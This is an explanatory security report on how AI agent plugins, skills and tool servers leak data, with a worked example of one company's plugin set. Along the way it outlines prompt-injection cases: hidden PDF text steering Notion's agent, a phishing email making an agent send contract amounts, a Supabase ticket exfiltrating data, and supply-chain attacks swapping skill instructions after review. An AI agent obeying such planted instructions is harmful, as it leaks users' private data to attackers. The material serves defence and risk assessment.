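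A single model can also get very different scores in different tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. In *FrontierBreach*, the same model's rate was 10.0%. Each figure applies to the attacks and tasks in that test, so none of them measures how likely a team's own agent is to resist.

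Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% against hostile text in outside content, which is about one failure in 35.

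An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. Similarly, in *The Framing Gap* (2026), GPT-4o completely resisted ten plain kinds of attack but leaked data when the request looked like routine data handling.

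Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack on that older model. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks consistently and is weak against others. Repetition therefore helps an attacker less than the formula predicts, but 100 attempts still succeeded more often than not. A stranger can send the heating company 100 emails for almost nothing, and the attack succeeds if any one of them works.

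## What checks before installation find, and what updates change

The heating company can check a plugin before any agent loads it. The team can read the plugin's files, scan them automatically, or run the plugin on a test machine and record what it sends.

| Check | What goes in | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The plugin's code and written instructions | Leftover print statements, hidden recipients, telemetry, instructions that send data somewhere unexpected | Code on a remote server, pages the agent fetches later, faults in components nobody opens |
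| Automated scanning | A copy of the plugin's files | Known malware, visible keys, suspicious commands and wording | Reworded attacks, linked pages, harmful uses of ordinary functions |
| Trial run | The installed plugin, test tasks, canaries and a traffic recorder | Data that leaves the machine during the test | Anything the test does not trigger, and whatever a remote operator does with the data |

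Checking one plugin at a time misses leaks that come from combining two, unless the trial run loads both.

### Reading code and instructions together

A reviewer can find faults that a test would never trigger. A single line in version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp added the hidden recipient, and anyone who compared that version with the previous one could have seen it.

A skill's code and instructions can each look harmless alone. Suppose a skill contains a script that uploads a file to a web address, and instructions telling the agent to back up every customer record it opens. Many skills need an upload script, and many companies want backups. A reviewer has to read both to learn that the records will go to a server belonging to the skill's author. Chen and colleagues say that 76.3% of the leaking skills in their study can be found only by reading the two together, though their filter counts suggest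 a lower share.

The reviewer also has to follow each reference to the next file. The software company Red Hat (2026) points out in its guidance on Claude Code plugins that a skill can invoke a command that runs a script that contacts a tool server, although the user agrees only to the installation. The security company ESET describes "debugging helper" skills that downloaded further scripts, which led to the theft of login keys. It warns that the harm may appear two or more stages after a harmless-looking start.

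Reading the raw text of a skill is safer than reading a formatted view, which can hide passages that the model still receives. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, mentions research in which a short hidden passage got an agent to send out login keys. Reviewers should also read the package that the company will install, not just the public repository. In the LiteLLM attack, the repository stayed clean while the packages on PyPI contained malicious code.

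Reading a plugin before installation is of little use when it runs on a remote tool server such as Asana's, because customers receive only the names, descriptions and arguments of the server's tools, not the code.

### What a scanner examines

Palo Alto Networks' *Submit a Skill for Scanning* describes a typical scanner. The customer uploads a skill as a ZIP archive, and the scanner analyses the files without running them (static analysis). It applies the customer's security rules and returns a verdict of "Allowed" or "Blocked".

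Some scanners look for patterns from known attacks, while others use a language model to work out what the files would do. In an example from Google Cloud, conventional security engines failed for several days to detect a malicious settings file for a code editor. Google's AI tool flagged the file because of the behaviour the settings implied. This is one case that the tool's vendor selected, so it does not show how often such tools succeed.

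Scanners also raise many false alarms. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe running SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They left its optional language model switched off. The scanner produced 276 findings that it rated high or critical, and they read every one:

| Result of reading the finding | Findings |
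|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 |
| Accurate, but not malicious | 7 |
| False alarm | 269 |

Four of the seven accurate findings concerned two old skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. This instruction creates a real risk of a leak, so the scan was useful even though it found no malware. The false alarms included skills that quoted hostile instructions to warn the agent about them, and security hooks that contained the credential patterns they were meant to block. The total of 276 excludes another 5,174 alerts that a single rule produced on components inside two plugins.

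Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills of their own, and the scanner blocked nine. With only ten samples, the true detection rate for skills like these could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Real attackers may also write skills that are harder to detect.

False alarms matter because most skills are harmless. Suppose a team scans 1,000 skills, of which 5 are malicious, roughly the share Chen and colleagues found. If the scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the expected numbers are:

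- malicious skills flagged: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- harmless skills flagged: 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50

Only about one in twelve flagged skills would be malicious. Someone still has to read the flagged skills, and a reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a malicious skill too.

An attacker can also get a malicious skill past a scanner by testing it against that scanner and changing it until it passes, while the defender may scan it only once. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and the skill directory skills.sh, according to The Hacker News (2026).

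Screening a whole marketplace can miss malicious skills, as it did at ClawHub. After the early malware campaigns, ClawHub added scans by VirusTotal and ClawScan. In an analysis covering February to May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. The count alone is not enough to estimate how often the screening fails.

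### What the scanning totals count

VirusTotal checks files that people and companies send it. In early February, it reported detecting hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). By October, it had analysed 35,878 submitted skills (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026).

These submissions are not a random sample of published skills. Some people submit a file because it worries them, which raises the share of malicious files, while a marketplace may submit everything it receives, which lowers that share. Dividing the February count, which is in the hundreds, by the October count of 35,878 would also not give a meaningful share, because the two counts cover different periods.

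ESET's figures are closer to a survey of the skills available. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company examined about 900,000 skills in public repositories during the first half of 2026. By the end of that period, ESET considered over 25,000 of them (about 2.8%) suspicious and had blocked over 3,000 (about 0.33%) as malicious. The malicious share falls between the 0.16% and 0.5% from the sandbox studies described earlier.

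ESET counted about 600 malicious skills at the start of the period, and the count then rose fivefold. Part of that rise may reflect growth in the number of skills available to scan, so it does not show that the average skill became five times as dangerous.

The share of skills that a scanner flags depends heavily on which category it reports. Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills, described in *Technical Report* (2026), found critical-level issues in 13.4% of them, or about 534 skills, but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. The critical issues included exposed secrets, which an honest author can leave behind by mistake, so quoting 13.4% as the share of malicious skills overstates that share several times over.

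### Trial runs with canaries

A trial run tests what a plugin does. The team installs it on an isolated machine, puts canaries in the files and accounts it can reach, gives the agent realistic tasks and records all network traffic. Chen and colleagues used a version of this method to test published skills. A trial run can reveal a plugin that sends out data by itself.

Most traffic is encrypted, so the team needs to route it through a proxy that can decrypt it, or at least check every destination. Checking destinations would not have exposed postmark-mcp, which contacted only Postmark, so the team also needs to compare each message sent with the one requested.

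Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, reports that running skills in a contained environment exposed dozens of malicious ones that evade static detection. It announced this when launching AI Total, a free service that runs skills this way. The announcement gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

A few test runs can miss an intermittent leak. If the runs are independent, a plugin that leaks in 10% of them would show no leak in three runs 73% of the time (0.9^3). A team would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. But more runs of the same task don't help if the leak happens only after an error or on a certain date, so the tasks should include first-time setup, a failed call and something close to the company's ordinary work.

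The test machine also needs protection. Trent recounts how an AI model published a credential-stealing package on PyPI during a security evaluation. One of the 15 outside systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from the scanner gave access to more systems. A test machine should therefore hold only dummy credentials and have no connection to the company's real network.

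### How an approved plugin changes

A check covers a plugin only as it was that day, and the plugin can change later, most obviously through an update. According to Red Hat, Claude Code plugins can lack a fixed version, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever code is in the repository at that moment. Li and colleagues found in their September 2026 study of hooks that an update can add hooks to an approved plugin without requiring new approval from the user.

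A remote tool server can change without any update on the user's machine. Its operator can edit the code that handles customer records, and the agent will keep calling the same tool at the same address. The server can also send a new tool description, as the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration did on its second launch.

The plugin's owner can change too. In *Plugin4Shell*, the security company AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Both numbers are AIR's own.

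Finally, a skill may refer to a web page that its author does not control. Developers often use made-up web addresses as placeholders in examples, and someone else may already own these addresses or register them later. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Manifold Security found that placeholder addresses in 349 skills redirected visitors to scams. The same addresses appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw them, so a reviewer who opened a link might have found nothing wrong.

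### AIR's skill with a replaceable web page

In June 2026 AIR published an experiment that used a linked page deliberately. It had written a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The experiment went as follows, according to The Hacker News:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub that had about 36,000 stars, which users award to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days.
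2. The skill told the agent to follow setup instructions on an outside website. AIR owned the site, but at first it led to the real Stitch documentation.
3. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, marked the skill safe. They examined the files but not the page behind the link.
4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

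The skill's own files did not need to change at step 5. A second scan of them would have given the same result as the first, and a comparison with the approved copy would have found no differences.

AIR sells security products and used its report to promote a marketplace of its own. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked what he could from the records on GitHub:

| Claim | Support |
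|---|---|
| The skill contained no malicious code and sent agents to an outside page for setup | Hoppe read the file, which was still public on 23 September |
| The skill went through a review and entered the collection | Hoppe found the submission and the review on GitHub |
| About 26,000 agents ran the script | AIR's own count |
| Some of those agents belonged to corporate accounts | AIR's own statement |
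| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR's own statement |

AIR based its count on the email addresses the script sent back. GitHub's public records cannot confirm the count because they do not show who ran the skill. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, which goes further than collecting an email address. A hostile script could have read files, but how many would have depended on each agent's permissions and sandbox.

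The file's instructions were ones an honest author might write for a new product, so a reviewer could have found the problem only by noticing that the web address did not belong to Google. Anthropic's documentation already warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because those pages can change after review, as The Hacker News notes.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious after six days

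Criminals used a similar delay in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign that copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | An attacker copies Paperclip's public code, including its skills |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still harmless |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
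| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove the listings and repositories |

A team that checked the skill files on 5 July would have found exact copies of the legitimate files. By 11 July the listing had gained installs and a place among the site's trending skills, and the malicious version inherited both.

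The harmful instructions were in a secondary document, which the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent following them would download and run a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. In a trial run with a different task, the agent might never have opened that document. Zenity Labs found the campaign by running many skills in containment and observing the theft of credentials.

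The same attacker also published two Python packages on PyPI. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills remained available for about three weeks. One package's published file contained the stealer even though its public source code was harmless, which is another reason to inspect the file that will run.

skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs across the copied skills by 2 August. Headlines turned this into 1.7 million downloads, though TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains in its text that the figure does not count unique users. Someone who installed six of the skills would count six times. Several of the skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs, so if most users installed the whole family, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million.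 Even that could include repeated installations by the same person.

An install does not necessarily mean a theft. Some people installed the skills before 11 July, and other users' agents may never have opened the setup document. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. Removing the listings did not delete the copies on users' machines, which stayed dangerous for as long as the attacker's server supplied the program.

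### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked version

A marketplace can guard against later changes by pinning each plugin, which means fixing it to the version that somebody reviewed. Git, which most software projects use to track changes, gives every saved version an identifier calculated from its contents. The marketplace records the reviewed version's identifier, and the coding agent is supposed to install exactly that version.

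On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed that four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

In Claude Code and Codex, plugins update automatically by default, so the replacement could arrive without any action by the user. A company that reviewed and pinned every plugin would have been exposed as well. Trent describes the state of the fixes:

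| Coding agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix when AIR disclosed the flaw |
| Gemini CLI | Google began phasing out the product instead of fixing it |

The "millions" of affected agents in AIR's headline is an estimate of how many ran vulnerable software, not how many were attacked. An attacker also needed control of a plugin that the victim had installed, which limits the flaw's reach, although the repository takeovers that AIR describes are one way to gain that control.

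### What re-approval requires

A sound rule first requires the team to record exactly which release it approved, including the versions of any components the plugin installs, and to turn off automatic updates for the plugin. Otherwise, nobody can tell which code the reviewer read.

The team then needs a content hash, a short string calculated from the plugin's files. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different hash, and finding different files with the same hash is practically impossible. Each time the middleware loads the plugin, it or a small program that runs before it should recalculate the hash from the installed files and stop if the result differs from the team's hash. This check would have exposed the substitution in Plugin4Shell because it tests the files rather than the version the agent reports.

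A matching hash shows that the files are unchanged, but not that they were safe to begin with. It would not have stopped AIR's skill, whose files never changed. The team therefore has to copy any outside instructions into the approved package or block the agent from fetching them, and do the same for programs that a plugin downloads when it starts.

For a remote server, the team can save the tool names, descriptions and arguments and require approval when any of them changes. It cannot calculate a hash of code on someone else's machine. Repeating the canary test at intervals may catch some changes to that code, but between tests the company has to trust the operator.

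Every change then needs a review before the new version loads. The reviewer can compare the new version with the approved one line by line, which takes much less time than rereading the whole plugin. The reviewer can also repeat the scan and trial run. A new hook, web address or permission deserves attention even if the release notes describe a minor fix. For example, if the heating company's email plugin gains a hook that runs on every tool call, it can receive the path of Whitlock's file as well as the emails it sends.

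Reviewing every change also delays security fixes. A team that takes a month to approve an update will run a plugin with a known bug for that month, so it needs a faster review for urgent fixes and a way to switch the plugin off in the meantime. The coding agent should still be updated promptly, because a pinned plugin remained vulnerable to Plugin4Shell until the agent had the fix.

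## Working out what a given set of plugins can disclose

Reviewing plugins one at a time misses leaks that come from combining them, so a team also has to review the whole set together. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a study of 10,121 tool servers, reports 19 confirmed security problems that involved a chain of tools. None of them appeared when the researchers ran only the last tool in each chain.

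A security team can work out the exposure of its own set of plugins in six steps:

1. List every component that the middleware loads.
2. For each one, record what it can read, where it can send data, whether it runs inside the middleware, who can change it and how sensitive the data is.
3. Write down each plugin's direct routes, which run from everything its own code can read to everywhere that code can send.
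4. For each session, pair every source with every sink. Each pair is a possible model-carried route.
5. Rank the routes and deal with the worst first.
6. Repeat the steps when the set changes.

### What to record

The list should come from the running middleware, because people forget plugins they installed for a single job. A package that combines a tool server with hooks should have a separate entry for each. The list should also include built-in tools for files and web pages, the connection to the model's provider, and any router in between, although people don't usually think of these as plugins. Files like OpenClaw's USER.md belong on it too, since they enter the context with every request.

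| Record | What to check | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The results its tools return, and the folders, accounts and environment variables open to it | A local server without a sandbox can open any file that the user can |
| Where it can send | Its network access, and every argument that accepts free text | A lookup tool shows its operator whatever the model types |
| Whether it runs inside the middleware | How the middleware loads it | An in-process extension can read conversations without any tool call |
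| Who can change it | The author, the server's operator and anyone who controls the repository | A remote server can change without an update |
| How sensitive the data is | The most private item within reach, not the typical one | Free-text notes and old attachments |

Free-text arguments need particular care because an agent can put private data in them. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that Abi Raghuram demonstrated in September 2025 on the agent in Notion, a note-taking app. Hidden text in a PDF made the agent put client names and revenue into a web search.

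It also helps to know which plugins can bring in text written by outsiders. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts tools into those that take in outside content, those that read private data and those that reach the network. One tool can belong to all three groups.

### Finding the routes

The team should assume that a plugin can directly send anything its code can read to any address it can reach. A file server in a sandbox with one folder and no network access cannot send data directly to a third party, but the same server without a sandbox can send any of the user's files anywhere. A remote server can pass on whatever it receives, along with the contents of any account the user has linked to it.

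A model-carried route needs a source whose output the model can see and a sink whose input the model can write. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, state this more exactly. They link an output *o* of one skill to an input *i* of another only if:

`Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)`

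The symbol ∧ means "and", so all four conditions have to hold.

| Condition | Meaning | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The input accepts this type of data | A document, where the tool takes only a date |
| Observable | The output reaches the context or the agent's working files | A scanning skill that writes its results to a private log |
| Controllable | The agent can supply the input | A skill that needs a login token the agent cannot provide |
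| Evidenced | The skills' files support both of the previous claims | A guess from a vague description |

The researchers applied this test to 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. They found 612 chains that could break a security rule, such as a ban on sending private data to outsiders, and attacked each one by placing hostile text in outside content. With the model GLM-5.1, the attacks worked in 85.6% of tests across three kinds of middleware. For comparison, they linked every skill tagged as a source to every skill tagged as a sink, and attacks on a sample of those links worked in 16.5% of tests.

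However, the stricter method also discards real routes. Among 1,062 popular skills, tag matching produced 829,462 links, while the stricter method kept 13 chains. Li, Fu and colleagues tested 500 of the links, and 8 (1.6%) worked even on the middleware where attacks succeeded least often. If that share held for the rest, about 13,000 links would work, a thousand times as many as the stricter method kept. A team can use the four conditions to decide which pairs to examine first, but it should not delete a pair just because it seems to fail one of them.

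Matching by capability alone has the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills that their rules classed as harmless. Their program flagged 22.25% of the pairs for combining abilities in a risky way, such as reading files and connecting to the network. A person then reviewed 200 of the warnings. After weighting for how common each type of warning was, only 18.2% described a real risk. Among the reviewed warnings about file reading combined with network access, 2 of 20 did.

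Many of the false alarms arose because the program searched for keywords and could count a sentence in the documentation as network access. A team that examines its own dozen plugins can avoid that mistake by checking what each tool does. The 18.2% figure is also uncertain, since it depends on one reviewer who had already seen two models' verdicts.

Data can also pass between plugins without going through the model, for example through a shared folder or an environment variable. Li, Fu and colleagues leave out these channels, which can connect separate sessions. If the heating company's agent saves a summary of Dana Whitlock's record in a shared folder on Monday, a Tuesday session with no access to the customer database can still email it to someone. The team should therefore list a shared folder as a source in every session that can read it.

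### A worked example

Suppose the heating company's agent loads six plugins in one session. The company runs the file reader, database server and web fetcher in separate sandboxes, and other companies operate the email and weather servers.

| Plugin | What it can read | Where it can send | Inside the middleware? | Who can change it | Most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | One shared folder | Nowhere outside | No | The company | Contractors' quotes, job sheets |
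| Customer database | All customer records | Nowhere outside | No | The company | Account numbers, payment disputes |
| Email | The messages it receives from the agent | Any email address | No | Its operator | Whatever the model writes |
| Web fetch | Public web pages | Any website | No | The company | Whatever the model puts in a web address |
| Weather | The text it receives from the agent | Its operator | No | Its operator | Whatever the model writes |
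| Analytics | Everything the middleware's process can read | Its vendor | Yes | Its vendor, through updates | All of the above, plus transcripts and login tokens |

The file reader and the database are sources. Email is a sink. Web fetch is also a sink, because the model writes the web address and the site's owner can read it. Two sources and two sinks give four source-sink pairs.

The weather tool only needs the name of a town, but it accepts free text. The model could send it Whitlock's full address, or a sentence explaining why her boiler repair depends on the frost. That makes it a third sink, and the number of pairs rises to 2 × 3 = 6:

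| Source | To email | To web fetch | To weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | One contractor's quote goes to another | The text of a job sheet goes into a web address | A job description goes to the operator instead of a town |
| Customer database | A payment dispute goes to a contractor | Account numbers go into a web address | A customer's full address goes to the operator |

The analytics plugin is not in this table because it can leak data without the model. It runs inside the middleware, so its code can send its vendor the conversation, the results from both sources, old transcripts and login tokens. It can do this whatever other plugins the company loads, so removing the email, web and weather tools would eliminate all six pairs but not this route.

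The email and weather servers can also leak smaller amounts of data directly, since their operators can copy the text they receive, as postmark-mcp's developer did. The model's provider also receives the full context, and the company has to judge that transfer under its account terms.

To rank the routes, the company can consider how much private data could leave, who chooses the recipient, and whether an outsider could set off the leak:

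| Rank | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analytics plugin to its vendor | It covers all the data, and no tool call reveals it |
| 2 | Database to web fetch | It covers every customer, and a hostile page can supply the instructions and receive the data |
| 3 | Database to email | It covers every customer, but staff can check the recipient and text before the email goes out |
| 4 | File reader to web fetch | It resembles rank 2, but with less sensitive data |
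| 5 | File reader to email | It resembles rank 3, but with less sensitive data |
| 6 | Either source to weather | The data can only go to one company, which did not ask for it |

The route through the analytics plugin ranks first because of what the plugin could send, not because there is evidence that it sends anything. If the company reads the plugin's code and finds that it transmits only a daily count of tool calls, the company can move the route down the list until the plugin's next update.

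Removing web fetch would delete two pairs and close the easiest way for a stranger's text to reach the model in this set. That text could contain instructions to use the email tool. If the email plugin also read the inbox, a stranger's text could reach the model that way too. Li, Fu and colleagues tested that combination with one skill that read an inbox and another that sent email. The inbox held a message with confidential contract amounts and a phishing email that asked for them. When the user told the agent to check the emails and "handle what's needed", it sent the amounts to the attacker, but it did not do so when the sending skill was removed.

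One plugin can also be both the source and the sink in a pair. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how an agent using the tool server of the database service Supabase could read a hostile support ticket, fetch private data from another table and write it into the ticket, where the attacker could see it. If the heating company's database plugin could write to a page that customers see, it would become a fourth sink, making 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, including one from the database to itself. The team should therefore classify each function of a plugin separately.

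### When the set changes

Each new sink adds one pair for every source, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of plugins. Five sources and five sinks give 25 pairs, and ten of each give 100. When a sink is added, the team only has to examine that plugin's direct routes and its pair with each source.

The team should repeat the exercise after adding a plugin and after any update, new permission, newly shared folder or change of model. If the file reader gains access to the payroll folder, for example, the number of pairs stays the same, but three of them become much more serious.

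Wang and colleagues propose an automatic check that runs when someone installs a skill and takes less than a millisecond. Its first mode warns only if the new skill gives the whole set a new risky combination of abilities. In the worked example, this mode would not flag the weather tool, because the set could already read files and reach the network. The second mode compares the new skill with each existing one, so it would report the new pairs that the weather tool creates. A team that uses such a check needs the second mode, since most sets of plugins soon contain every basic ability.

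### The chance of loading a malicious plugin

The map of routes shows what could leak, but not how likely a leak is. For malicious plugins, the team can make a rough estimate from the share of plugins on a marketplace that were found to be malicious. If each plugin has a chance p of being malicious, independent of the others, the formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that at least one of n plugins is malicious.

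Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills among 17,022, so the proportion that are malicious, p, is 0.49%. For ten plugins, the chance of at least one malicious one is 1 − (1 − 83/17,022)^10, or 4.8%. For 50 it is 21.7%. Because the sample contains only 83 malicious skills, the figure for 50 could be from about 18% to 26% through random variation alone.

The choice of marketplace matters far more. The table repeats the calculation with two of the other counts of malicious skills given earlier:

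| Plugins | SkillsMP sample (83 in 17,022) | Sandbox tests that Chen and colleagues cite (157 in 98,380) | Koi's first audit of ClawHub (341 in 2,857) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 72% |
| 20 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 92% |
| 50 | 21.7% | 7.7% | 99.8% |

Nearly all the malicious skills in that audit came from one campaign, and people do not choose skills at random, so the 72% does not mean that most people with ten ClawHub skills had malware in February 2026.

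Real selections differ from random draws. The risk is probably lower for a company that installs only plugins from established software firms, and higher for one that searches an open marketplace for free cryptocurrency tools. The risks of different plugins can also be linked. If all ten come from one honest publisher, the chance that any is malicious is much lower than 4.8%, but someone who takes over that publisher's account could make all ten malicious at once. Attackers also reuse their work. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious program to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

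The malicious skills on a marketplace also change over time. SkillsMP removed all 83 after the researchers reported them, but new ones may have appeared since.

The estimate covers only credential theft. Chen and colleagues' keyword filter dropped skills that mentioned no password, key or similar secret, so the estimate could have missed a skill that secretly copied customer records. The sample also contained only skills, so it gives no rate for tool servers or in-process extensions.

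Negligent leaks are more common than malicious ones. At the rate estimated earlier for everyday use (200 in 17,022 skills), a set of ten skills has an 11% chance of including at least one that leaks data through negligence, and a set of 50 has a 45% chance. However, many of these leaks stay within the agent's context.

### What existing frameworks add

Security researchers have published several frameworks for these risks, the oldest in 2023. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) examined 268 ChatGPT plugins and grouped possible attacks by the attacker's goal and by who attacks whom among users, plugins and the platform. Plugins at that time ran on their developers' own servers.

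The best-known framework comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which tells people who combine tools themselves that they can stay safe only by never having all three conditions of the trifecta at once. A month later Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis, which draws a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls, labels the tools by trust, sensitivity and ability to send data out, and scores the dangerous sequences. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but places it in "Assess", the consultancy's category for techniques worth exploring.

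Other frameworks are catalogues of threats. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, and includes only those that someone has demonstrated. It also matches each threat to two lists from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation: the 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications and the 2026 Top 10 for agentic applications. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) analyses OpenClaw's code using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers.

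| Framework | What it adds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and colleagues | The question of who could harm whom, including the platform itself | Plugins that run on the user's machine |
| Lethal trifecta | A quick test for theft through hostile text | Accidental leaks, and plugins that send data out themselves |
| Toxic flow analysis | Routes through the particular tools a user has loaded | Data that a tool's code sends without a tool call |
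| MCP-38 | Causes specific to MCP, grouped by the kind of remedy | Plugins that do not use MCP, and the routes in a particular set |
| OWASP lists | Common names for the main risks | The routes in a particular set |
| MAESTRO analysis of OpenClaw | Weaknesses around the plugins, such as readable log folders and an exposed gateway | Which of the loaded plugins form a dangerous pair |

The trifecta applies to the worked example because the plugins include a customer database, a web fetcher and an email tool. Removing web fetch would break the trifecta if no other outside text could reach the model. The model could still put Whitlock's payment dispute in an email by mistake, since an accidental leak needs only a source and a sink. The analytics plugin could still send out everything it can read.

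Toxic flow analysis is the closest of these frameworks to step 4 of the procedure. Every model-carried leak starts at a source and ends at a sink, however many steps come between, so a team with 20 tools has to list at most 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The steps in between matter later, when the team decides where to block a route. Invariant Labs argues instead that a proper analysis has to consider every possible combination of tools, which for 20 tools means more than a million.

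Shen and colleagues criticise the OWASP list for LLM applications because it describes risks in single components and misses chains of tool calls. They consider the agentic list closer to what MCP users need but still too general. Their own taxonomy fills these gaps, which gives them a reason to stress them. The lists are still useful for checking whether a review omits a whole type of risk, and for reporting to managers or auditors who already know them.

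### Whether numerical scores are justified

The available data does not support scoring a set of plugins as precisely as 8.1 out of 10. Such scores usually combine how likely a leak is with how much harm it would do, and both are hard to quantify.

The chance of loading a malicious plugin depends heavily on the marketplace, as calculated above. The chance that an attack succeeds depends on the model and the middleware as well as the plugins. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran 128 test cases on 14 combinations of model and middleware, and attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. The model GLM-5.2 followed the attacker's instructions in 54.7% of runs on OpenClaw but only 12.6% on another platform, Nanobot. A score measured on Nanobot would therefore badly understate the risk on OpenClaw.

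Averages across models can also mislead. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested attacks that needed two skills. They succeeded about a third of the time on average when both skills were present, and at most 1.4% of the time when only one was. With both present, the rate for DeepSeek-V4 was over 90%, so a score based on the average would be far too low for a team using that model.

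Some published risk scores do not measure leaks. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) scores 222 open-source tool servers using catalogues of coding weaknesses and known attack methods, and reports at least one weakness in 86% of them. Programmers can use the results to decide what to fix, but the scores do not take into account the data that a company connects to a server, so a server would get the same score whether it held test files or real account numbers.

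Severity labels such as "critical" and "medium" have similar problems. Huang rates malicious plugins as critical but malicious skills from ClawHub as medium, although either can steal a user's data, and he does not explain how he chose the labels. Wang and colleagues set theirs by convention. In their human check, 2 of 20 warnings about downloading and running a program, a pattern they rated critical, were valid, compared with 9 of 20 for a pattern they rated one level lower.

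Turning labels into numbers and multiplying them makes this worse, because the ranking then depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the heating company rates both sensitivity and reach from 1 to 3. The route from the database to the weather tool scores 3 × 1 = 3, and the route from the file reader to email scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the email route looks riskier. If the company had rated its most sensitive data 5 instead of 3, the weather route would score 5 × 1 = 5 and look riskier than the email route, even though the plugins are the same.

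A ranking with written reasons, like the one in the worked example, avoids this false precision. It also lets a colleague dispute a particular reason, which is difficult with a total score of 8.1.

Counting routes is also sound, but six pairs are not necessarily twice as dangerous as three. One direct route from an in-process plugin can expose more than all six pairs together.

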